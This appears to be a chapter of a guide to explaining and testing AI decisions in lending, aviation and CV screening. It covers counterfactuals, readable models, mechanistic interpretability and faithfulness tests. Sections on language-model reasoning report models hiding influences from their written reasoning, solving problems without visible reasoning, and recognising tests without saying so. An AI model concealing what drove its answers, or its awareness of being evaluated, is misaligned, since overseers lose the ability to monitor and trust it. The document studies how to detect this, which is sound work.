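A counterfactual search looks directly for the change that the customer wants to know about. It finds the altered record x′ that is cheapest to reach and gets a different decision:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to F(x′) ≤ 0.25

The analyst has to decide how heavily to count each change and rule out impossible ones, such as becoming younger. If all 30 inputs are yes-or-no facts, a computer can try every combination of up to three changes in 4,525 runs. For inputs with many possible values, it can follow the gradient or use another search method. The line about a 28-knot crosswind in the diversion adviser's display is also a counterfactual. The software could find it by lowering the forecast one knot at a time and running the network ten more times.

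A decision often has several possible counterfactuals. One customer might be able to pay off a card while another would prefer to borrow less, so a bank should offer more than one realistic option where it can. A counterfactual also leaves out facts that did not need to change, so the bank's letter mentions the job history as well as the card balance.

The method works badly on raw images because the smallest change that alters a network's output is often noise too faint to see, which does not help a maintenance engineer understand the output. The search has to be restricted to realistic changes, such as removing a scratch from the picture.

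### Concepts and features of the whole model

Pixels are a poor vocabulary for a certifier who wants to know whether the landing system uses the painted markings at the start of the runway. A method called TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, tests a concept that people can name. The engineers collect perhaps 100 images with the markings and 100 without. They record the values in one of the network's hidden layers for each image, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that best separates them, v, represents the concept. For each test image, the engineers then calculate:

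sensitivity = ∇h(z) · v

Here z stands for the hidden values, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the output. If the result is positive, a small step towards "more markings" raises the output. The final score is the proportion of test images with a positive result. The engineers compare this score with scores for groups of random images.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect, so a tiny but consistent effect can score 100%. The direction may also represent white paint in general. TCAV only tests concepts that someone has thought of, so it could not have revealed the fault with displaced thresholds unless the engineers had already suspected it.

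Developers can also look for patterns without a list of concepts. They can run thousands of images through the network and see which ones activate a particular unit most. They can also generate an image that strongly activates the unit by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to maximise g(x) − R(x), where g(x) is the unit's value for image x and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. Cima and colleagues warn that different settings can produce quite different images and that published papers tend to show the most readable ones.

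Looking at a network's filters becomes impractical in later layers. In AlexNet, a well-known image network, people can view the 96 filters in the first layer as small colour pictures, but a later layer has 384 filters with 256 channels each. Cima and colleagues regard all these pictures as sanity checks that might expose a fault but cannot show that the network works correctly. They consider the data, the W-shaped process and the statistical argument about generalisation to be a global explanation in their own right, for readers with the expertise to follow it.

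### Examples and prototypes

A maintenance engineer who looks for cracks in X-ray images may learn most from similar cases. The software can compare the network's hidden values for the new image with those for its training images, and show the three closest matches along with what inspectors found. This needs only one run of the network and a search through stored values. But a similar case did not necessarily influence the output. Measuring its influence requires estimating how the output would change if the case had been left out of the training set, which takes a lot of computation for a deep network.

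Some models make predictions directly from examples, so the examples are the real reason for the output. A nearest-neighbour model might predict a 70% risk of default because seven of the ten most similar past borrowers defaulted. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to medicine and law, where practitioners check a decision against past cases. Prototype networks apply the idea to images by storing typical patches from the training images, measuring how closely parts of a new image resemble each patch, and adding up the weighted similarities.

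A deep network still measures the similarity, so a person may not see why two patches match. Examples also raise a privacy problem in lending, because the bank's reviewer may be allowed to see similar borrowers' files, but the bank can't send them to the customer.

### The case for a readable model

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A post hoc explanation can never match an opaque model perfectly, because a perfect match could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

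Readable models also make practical mistakes easier to notice. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. It also needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is equally accurate.

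Rudin has also proposed that deployers should not use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, predicts that such a rule would leave few or no black boxes in high-stakes use. Neither the AI Act nor EASA's guidance contains this rule. Proving that no similarly accurate readable model exists would be close to impossible, but it would be reasonable to expect a bank to show that it had tried to build one.

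A readable model need not be as crude as a scorecard. A generalised additive model (GAM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A bank can print each curve to see, for example, how the score changes with income. Lenders normally convert the score into a probability. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a type of GAM that can include selected pairs of inputs. A standard GAM without pairs that matched the other three risks exactly would put the customer's risk at 49% instead of 70%. Adding one pair, job history and card balance, corrects the estimate, and a person can read that pair as a four-cell table.

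Some models of this kind are hard to read in practice. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) finds that the shapes EBMs learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge, and 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple hill-shaped curve. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pairs.

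### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for tables of meaningful data such as loan applications, though engineers widely believe that opaque models are more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, correcting problems in the data and training again, and the most accurate models at the end were simple.

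More recent evidence is mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Its own benchmark tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, no method was consistently better, so a bank would have to try several. The benchmark compared readable models only with each other, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model.

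Other results suggest that standard readable models often sacrifice some accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The exception was a dataset on which it only equalled logistic regression, one of the simplest methods available. The new network matched XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on some datasets and fell slightly behind it on others.

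*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including EBMs and linear models, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. The best results came from combinations of many tuned models, which are much harder to interpret than single models. On small datasets, foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables, did best. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines one of these and finds some recognisable structure inside it, but notes that researchers still understand very little about how such models reach their predictions.

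The main TabArena ranking uses Elo scores, which measure how often one model beats another. A model that wins by a tiny margin every time gets a very high score, so the bank can't use the ranking to work out how many more loans a readable model would get wrong.

The bank's neural network may not be the most accurate opaque model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, and that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. Erickson and colleagues find that deep networks have caught up with boosted trees, but only when they are extensively tuned and combined.

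The bank should measure the difference in accuracy between the simple and opaque models on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity in steps and recording what each step gains. If the opaque model is 0.5 percentage points more accurate, it makes 50 fewer mistakes in 10,000 applications. Whether that justifies the extra work of producing and testing explanations depends on what those mistakes cost. For a model with 30 meaningful inputs, the bank should use the simple version unless the gain justifies that work.

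The case for readable models is weaker for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Cima and colleagues left transparent models out of their survey because they assumed, without testing, that such models could not perform well enough. Rudin, however, argues that designers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy. Prototype networks have come close to ordinary networks at identifying bird species, but locating runway corners to within two pixels is a very different task.

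Aviation applicants can use a neural network only for the part of the task that needs one. The landing system, for example, leaves the position calculation to conventional software. EASA notes that high safety standards are already leading some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from rules that people have written.

### The written reasoning of language models

The airline's recruiters might ask a chatbot to rank CVs. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which generates text one small piece at a time, and many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a plain-language explanation that requires no extra work. The written steps can also affect the ranking, because each piece of text becomes an input for the next.

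But the model does a lot of calculation for each piece, and most of it never appears in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore leave out more of how they reached an answer.

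An explanation that a recruiter requests after the ranking is weaker still, because it cannot have influenced the ranking. Recruiters should treat either kind of text as claims to check. If the chatbot wrote that a career break did not matter, they can remove the break from the CV and run the ranking again. They should run both versions several times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

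Aviation has little guidance on this. EASA groups LLMs with hybrid AI, which combines different approaches, and the 2024 *Concept Paper* does not yet cover that group.

### Where mechanistic interpretability stands in late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. If it succeeded completely, a certifier could trace an output back through understandable steps.

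The main obstacle has been that a single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the network's internal values a as a sum of simpler "features":

a ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each s is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. To test what a feature does, they strengthen or suppress it and see whether the output changes.

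The labels can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both appeared to represent "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other changed nothing, because that feature mainly concerned the numerical colour codes used in software. In a small follow-up test, an AI model tried to pick out the feature that affected the answer from groups of similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the usual examples alone and 0.381 when also told which later features each one affects. The results are preliminary, but a certifier should not accept a feature's label as evidence of what the feature does.

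*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach, which trains one language model to describe another's internal numerical values in words and a second to reconstruct the values from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

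On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team already monitors models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

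Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads a model's internal values to identify the concepts it represents partway through its calculation. Most of the improvement came from discarding noisy data.

Some researchers are much more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the tangle came mostly from poor designs and weak tools. Ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the units in the last layer of one image network easy to interpret, up from almost none. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that only about 2–4% of the cases examined remain unexplained. The image result is encouraging for certifiers of image systems, but even when they know what each unit responds to, someone still has to show how the units combine to produce an output.

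For now, mechanistic interpretability is a tool for developers and investigators who have full access to a model and a specific suspicion to test. It can't yet give a certifier a complete account of a large network, and such an account wouldn't be useful to a bank's customer.

### From question to method

The table assumes that the organisation has already decided against a readable model.

| Audience | Question | Method to try first | Main risk |
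|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | What does the model generally rely on? | Average size of SHAP values over many cases | The average hides groups that the model treats differently |
| Overseer of a CV tool | Which passages raised or lowered this score? | LIME or SHAP on passages of text | Different settings highlight different passages |
| Overseer of an LLM | Did this fact affect the ranking? | Remove the fact and repeat the ranking several times | Written reasoning looks convincing enough to skip the test |
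| Affected person | What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual search, with the main reasons alongside | The suggested change is unrealistic or changes other inputs too |
| Market surveillance authority | Does the model use a stand-in for age or sex? | SHAP values, then tests with altered records | Related inputs share the effect, so each looks harmless |
| Pilot | Why this airport, and what would change the advice? | Counterfactual on one input that the crew can check | The statement holds only if the other inputs stay the same |
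| Maintenance engineer | Has anyone seen a defect like this before? | Similar past cases | The cases look alike but did not influence the output |
| Developer of an image system | Where in the image does the error come from? | Integrated gradients, or Grad-CAM for a quick first look | The heatmap shows where but not how |
| Certifier | Does the network use the features it should? | Concept tests, followed by new test images | Nobody thinks of the concept that matters |
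| Accident investigator | Which part of the input caused this output? | Rerun the recorded input with one part changed | The altered input is unlike anything the model learned from |

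## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but it is much easier to produce one that is only plausible, meaning that it matches what the reader expects. A heatmap that highlights the runway looks right to the landing system's engineers because they would look there too, but the network may have used the edge of the grass. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Back to the Baseline* that researchers are prone to confirmation bias here, because an explanation that people understand need not represent the model's internal processes.

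Engineers can measure the landing system's accuracy because they know where the runway's corners are. They cannot check its heatmaps the same way, because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same is true of most models explained in practice. Tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. The tester changes the input, the model or the explanation method, and checks whether the results fit the explanation. EASA's validity objective, EXP-17, leaves the choice of test to the applicant.

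### Deletion and insertion

The two most popular tests come from *RISE* (2018), which proposed them because human judges can't tell whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Software ranks the pixels of an image by their importance in the heatmap.
2. It replaces the most important few per cent with a fill-in, such as black, and records the model's confidence.
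3. It repeats this with the next most important pixels until none are left.

If the heatmap is faithful, confidence in the deletion test should fall steeply at the start. The insertion test instead starts from an image that contains only the fill-in and restores the most important pixels first, so confidence should rise steeply. Both tests are scored by the area under the confidence curve. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a heatmap passes if this area is small for deletion and large for insertion.

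These invented figures show a deletion test on one image:

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's ranking | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Random ranking | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

An area of 0.30 means little without the second row, because any model loses confidence as its image disappears. Established methods do not always beat a random ranking. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) tested text classifiers on material unlike their training data. In one case, a random ranking scored 0.27 on a deletion measure where higher is better, while three established methods scored 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27. The study recommends trusting a method on such material only if it beats the random ranking.

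The start of the curve matters most. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) reports experiments on image models in which the drop in confidence had passed 0.9 by the time 30% of the pixels were removed, and hardly changed after that. This happened with every ranking tested, including a random one, so the rest of the curve could not separate good explanations from bad ones.

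### A runway detector that fails

In a hypothetical test, a runway detector is 95% confident that an image contains a runway. Masking the heatmap's top-ranked pixels in black lowers its confidence to 90%, while masking the same number of random pixels lowers it to 88%.

The heatmap failed the test on this image. If it had identified the most important pixels, masking them should have worsened the detector's output more than masking random ones, but it worsened it less. The engineers can't use this heatmap as evidence that the detector relies on the runway.

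But the result does not prove the heatmap is wrong. The detector may have two clues, either of which is enough, such as the painted markings and the edges of the pavement. If the heatmap correctly highlights the markings, masking them changes little because the edges remain.

The masking itself may also cause this result. The top-ranked pixels probably form one compact patch, so masking them leaves most of the picture intact. Random pixels are scattered, so masking them covers the whole picture in black specks and breaks up its lines. The detector was not trained on images like this, and its confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing.

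A fairer comparison would mask a patch of the same shape and size in random places. Suppose the engineers try 200 places, and confidence falls to 0.90 or below in only six of them. The heatmap's patch then matters more than about 97% of the alternatives, and the specks explain the earlier failure. If most of the random patches lower confidence further than the heatmap's patch does, the heatmap still fails the test. Either way, the engineers should repeat the test on many images and with several fill-ins.

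They should also compare images that start with similar confidence, because confidence can fall further from 0.95 than from 0.60. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore groups images by starting confidence before comparing how faithful the heatmaps are in two settings. For the landing system, this would keep dim evening images from making a method look worse, or better, than it is. If a heatmap explains the position of a corner, they should instead measure how far the corner moves.

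### The choice of fill-in and of measure

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 photographs, varying only the fill-in. The fill-ins included black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the fill-in. They proved that this can happen even with the simplest possible model, a weighted sum. Integrated gradients is among the best methods when the fill-in is zero, while plain gradients are among the best when random noise is added instead.

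The insertion ranking was more stable, but that stability was misleading because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the network's training images. The test therefore mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the picture look normal again. No existing fill-in both removed information well and kept the image natural. Picard and colleagues propose computing a fill-in for each model, which balances these two aims better.

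One alternative is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every training image and train a new network on the results. Because the new network has learned from masked images, their unfamiliarity no longer causes errors. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, cites an earlier benchmark of this kind in which several methods performed close to random rankings. However, retraining shows whether the removed pixels contain useful information, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them.

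These tests often disagree. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that retraining, deletion and insertion ranked the same methods differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them checks whether the highlighted inputs are enough to produce the output, and another checks whether the output depends on them. These can conflict when a detector has two clues that are each sufficient. A heatmap of the painted markings then passes the first check but fails the second, because the detector can still rely on the other clue.

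Shanklin and colleagues sensibly conclude that "faithful" can be measured in more than one way, and that an organisation has to justify its choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. A certifier who wants to know whether the detector could work without the markings needs a deletion test. The bank's letter makes a more specific claim about the effect of a lower card balance, which the bank can test by running the model on the same record with the balance lowered.

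Some measures are too easy to be useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients trivially pass a test of whether their feature scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, because they are designed to produce scores that do.

### Randomising the model's weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing each new heatmap with the original. A heatmap method passes if its heatmaps change substantially.

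The largest network in the study was Inception v3, an image classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 stages. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model.

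People could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heatmaps after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost at once, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its heatmaps should differ from the original network's, because the labels it learned had no relation to the pictures. The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, but those from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, which resemble the landing system more closely than classifiers do.

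Two replies limit what can be concluded from a failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when the methods were tested by covering parts of the image.

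Passing the test is also weak evidence. A program that drew a new random heatmap every time would pass, because its heatmaps would differ after the weights changed. The engineers should also run the method twice on the unchanged network and check that the two heatmaps match. The test takes little compute and can rule out an unsuitable method early, but it can't show that a particular heatmap is right.

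### Stability under small changes

The stability test changes the input by an amount too small to matter, such as the noise of the aircraft's camera, and computes the explanation again. The explanation method passes if the output and the explanation both stay nearly the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which imperceptible changes to the input altered the heatmaps, so applicants can't assume that a method is stable.

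The applicant should set the limits before running the test. For the landing system, the applicant might add realistic noise to 1,000 images and keep those where the corners move by less than a tenth of a pixel. It could then require the ten most important regions to stay the same in 95% of the images it kept.

A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since an edge detector's picture is also very stable. A change in an explanation isn't always a fault, either. Two customers on either side of the bank's €4,000 threshold for card debt may differ by one euro, and faithful explanations for the two should then differ as well. The test should therefore count only cases where the output barely changes, and the applicant should examine the others separately.

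### Agreement between methods

Another check is to explain the same output with several methods and compare the explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried most about differences in the top inputs, their order, and whether each input raised or lowered the output. They mostly ignored the raw numbers, which the methods express on different scales.

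The study turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the inputs that are also in the same position in both lists. If one method lists card balance, job history and income for the bank's customer, and another lists job history, card balance and missed payments, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is zero.

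Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets:

- On tables about criminal defendants and loan applicants, agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. It was lower for the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven.
- On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

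In 86% of responses to a further online study of about 25 practitioners, people either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions, as a counterfactual and a Shapley value do. Agreement can also mislead. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently, as expected, since SmoothGrad averages gradients. Developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does, and agreement is then no longer independent evidence. Agreement is useful when the methods work differently but address the same question.

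An interested party can produce a post hoc explanation that makes the model look better than it is. An authority should therefore ask a provider which explanation methods it tried, as well as which one it reported.

### Models with a known mechanism

Engineers can test an explanation method on a model built so that they know what its output depends on. For the landing system, they could train a copy of the network on artificial images in which only the painted markings reveal the runway's position. The method passes if its heatmaps highlight the markings in nearly every image. A pass shows that the method can find this kind of cause, though the real network may be harder to explain.

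The best-known critique of Shapley values uses models small enough to check completely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, and changing the second makes no difference.

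SHAP compares this output with the average over all four possible cases, which is 0.75:

| Order | First input adds | Second input adds |
|---|---|---|
| First input first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Second input first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The input that settles the result gets zero, and the one that makes no difference gets all the credit.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measured how common this is in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. They checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases. This happened in about 10% of all cases. In models trained on six public datasets,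 the share of cases ranged from 3% to 59%.

In a comparison with exact Shapley values, the SHAP software ranked the inputs in exactly the same order in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases.

Defenders reply that SHAP has worked well in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, based on discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. A stronger reply is that SHAP's defenders and critics define importance differently. In the example, learning that the second input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and SHAP measures such shifts.

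The definition matters for the bank's customer. With the other 28 inputs fixed, the high card balance guarantees a refusal whatever the job history, so the short job history is irrelevant to the decision in the critics' sense. But it still raises the estimate, and the customer has good reason to know that. The bank should say whether it is explaining the decision or the estimate.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores, which give a set of inputs a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. They compared the top five inputs under these scores with SHAP's and found "essentially no correlation", although the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about flowers to zero on images of handwritten digits. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports better results for SHAP. On a scale where random rankings score about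 zero and perfect ones score 1, SHAP averaged 0.62 for models that predict house prices, but scored only about 0.3 on wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements. SHAP is therefore often informative on tables of data, but a bank can't assume that it has ranked one customer's inputs correctly.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The limit concerns methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that a method's numbers add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear means that it treats inputs separately if the model does.

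For example, a model might predict risk from a single input, card debt. The customer owes €6,000, and the baseline is a customer who owes nothing. Because the method is complete, the attribution to card debt must equal the predicted risk at €6,000 minus the predicted risk at €0.

| Model | Risk at €0 | Risk at €6,000 | Risk at €6,500 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
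| Second | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but more debt raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. The first and third behave identically near the customer, but their attributions differ because they give different outputs for a debt-free customer.

The theorem extends this to any rule for reading the model's behaviour near a case from the attribution:

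specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the reader wants to know whether the risk rises or falls with debt. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being correct across all the models where the risk rises, and sensitivity is the same for models where it falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the theorem shows that no rule can do better in the worst case. The theorem assumes a range of possible models as rich as neural networks and a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood of the case.

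Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable on real models than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

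*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions can fail even on very simple functions if several inputs are correlated. It also shows that methods that score groups of inputs can avoid this failure. A bank could, for example, give income and savings a single joint score if they usually rise and fall together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take many runs. They calculate that, for one class of smooth models, about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. The bank's customer has a much narrower question, and the bank can answer it with one run for each change it wants to suggest.

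### Whether written reasoning names the real cause

Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases was as low as 25%, according to a review of earlier work in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

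*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, which can appear without giving the model a hint. A model may answer two logically contradictory questions the same way and give different reasoning for each. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint experiment on newer models. These models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but rarely in the final answer, so a recruiter who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgments. The measurement was also uncertain, because one grader put the models' faithfulness at 69.7% and another at 82.6%. That gap is large enough to change which of two similar models appears more faithful.

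The airline could run the same test on a chatbot that ranks CVs. It might add to 200 CVs a sentence saying that a senior manager recommended the applicant, and run each CV several times with and without the sentence. Suppose the sentence consistently changes the ranking of 60 applicants, and the chatbot's reasoning mentions it for 18 of them. The acknowledgement rate is 30%, and recruiters who relied on the reasoning would have missed the influence in the other 42 cases.

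A high rate would apply only to that kind of hint. A model that readily mentions a manager's recommendation might never mention an applicant's surname. The airline would have to test each influence it worries about and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What each result allows an organisation to claim

The technical file should identify the model version, the explanation method and its settings, the values used to replace removed inputs, the number of cases and the comparison with random rankings. It should also include the tests the explanation failed. The table gives the strongest claim that passing each test would support.

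| Test | Result that counts as a pass | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | The heatmap clearly beats random patches on most images and with several fill-ins | In the tested images, the highlighted areas affected the output more than other areas did | The heatmap shows everything the model used |
| Random weights | Explanations change substantially, but stay the same when the weights do | The method responds to what this model has learned | Any particular explanation is correct |
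| Small input changes | The explanation stays within limits set in advance whenever the output does | Ordinary noise does not determine the explanation | The explanation is faithful |
| Agreement between methods | Methods that work differently give the same main inputs and directions | The conclusion does not depend on one method | The methods do not share an error |
| Known mechanism | The method finds the planted cause in nearly every case | The method can detect this kind of cause | It has found the cause in the real model |
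| Rerun with one input changed | The output changes as the explanation says | This statement is true for this case and model version | It holds for other cases or larger changes |
| Planted hint | The written reasoning mentions the hint in nearly every case where it changed the answer | The model usually discloses this kind of influence | Its reasoning is complete |

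## Testing whether the explanation helps its reader

An explanation can describe the model's behaviour exactly and still not help its reader. The CV tool might highlight the passages that changed an applicant's score, but recruiters could glance at them, feel reassured and shortlist the wrong people. Tests of the model can't reveal this, so the provider needs to run an experiment with recruiters.

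### What counts as help

Measuring only the accuracy of people's decisions can hide whether they catch the system's errors. Suppose the CV tool gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 applicants. Anna accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so she makes 72 + 2 = 74 correct decisions. Ben accepts 75% of the right recommendations and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, so he makes 60 + 14 = 74. They are equally accurate, but Anna misses 18 of the tool's 20 errors and Ben misses six. Catching such errors is a large part of an overseer's role under Article 14.

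Researchers call Ben's behaviour appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A simple "reliance score" averages the percentage of right advice a person accepts and the percentage of wrong advice they reject. Anna scores 50, the same as someone who accepts all advice, and Ben scores 72.5.

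Time and workload also matter, because a recruiter with 200 CVs to read or a pilot with thirty seconds may not be able to use an explanation that requires study. An explanation is useful to the bank's customer if it helps them find a mistake in the data, learn what to change, or contest the decision when they have grounds to.

Satisfaction and stated trust are poor substitutes for any of these. In one experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether beer reviews were positive with an AI's help. Of those who saw explanations written by an expert, 70% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate.

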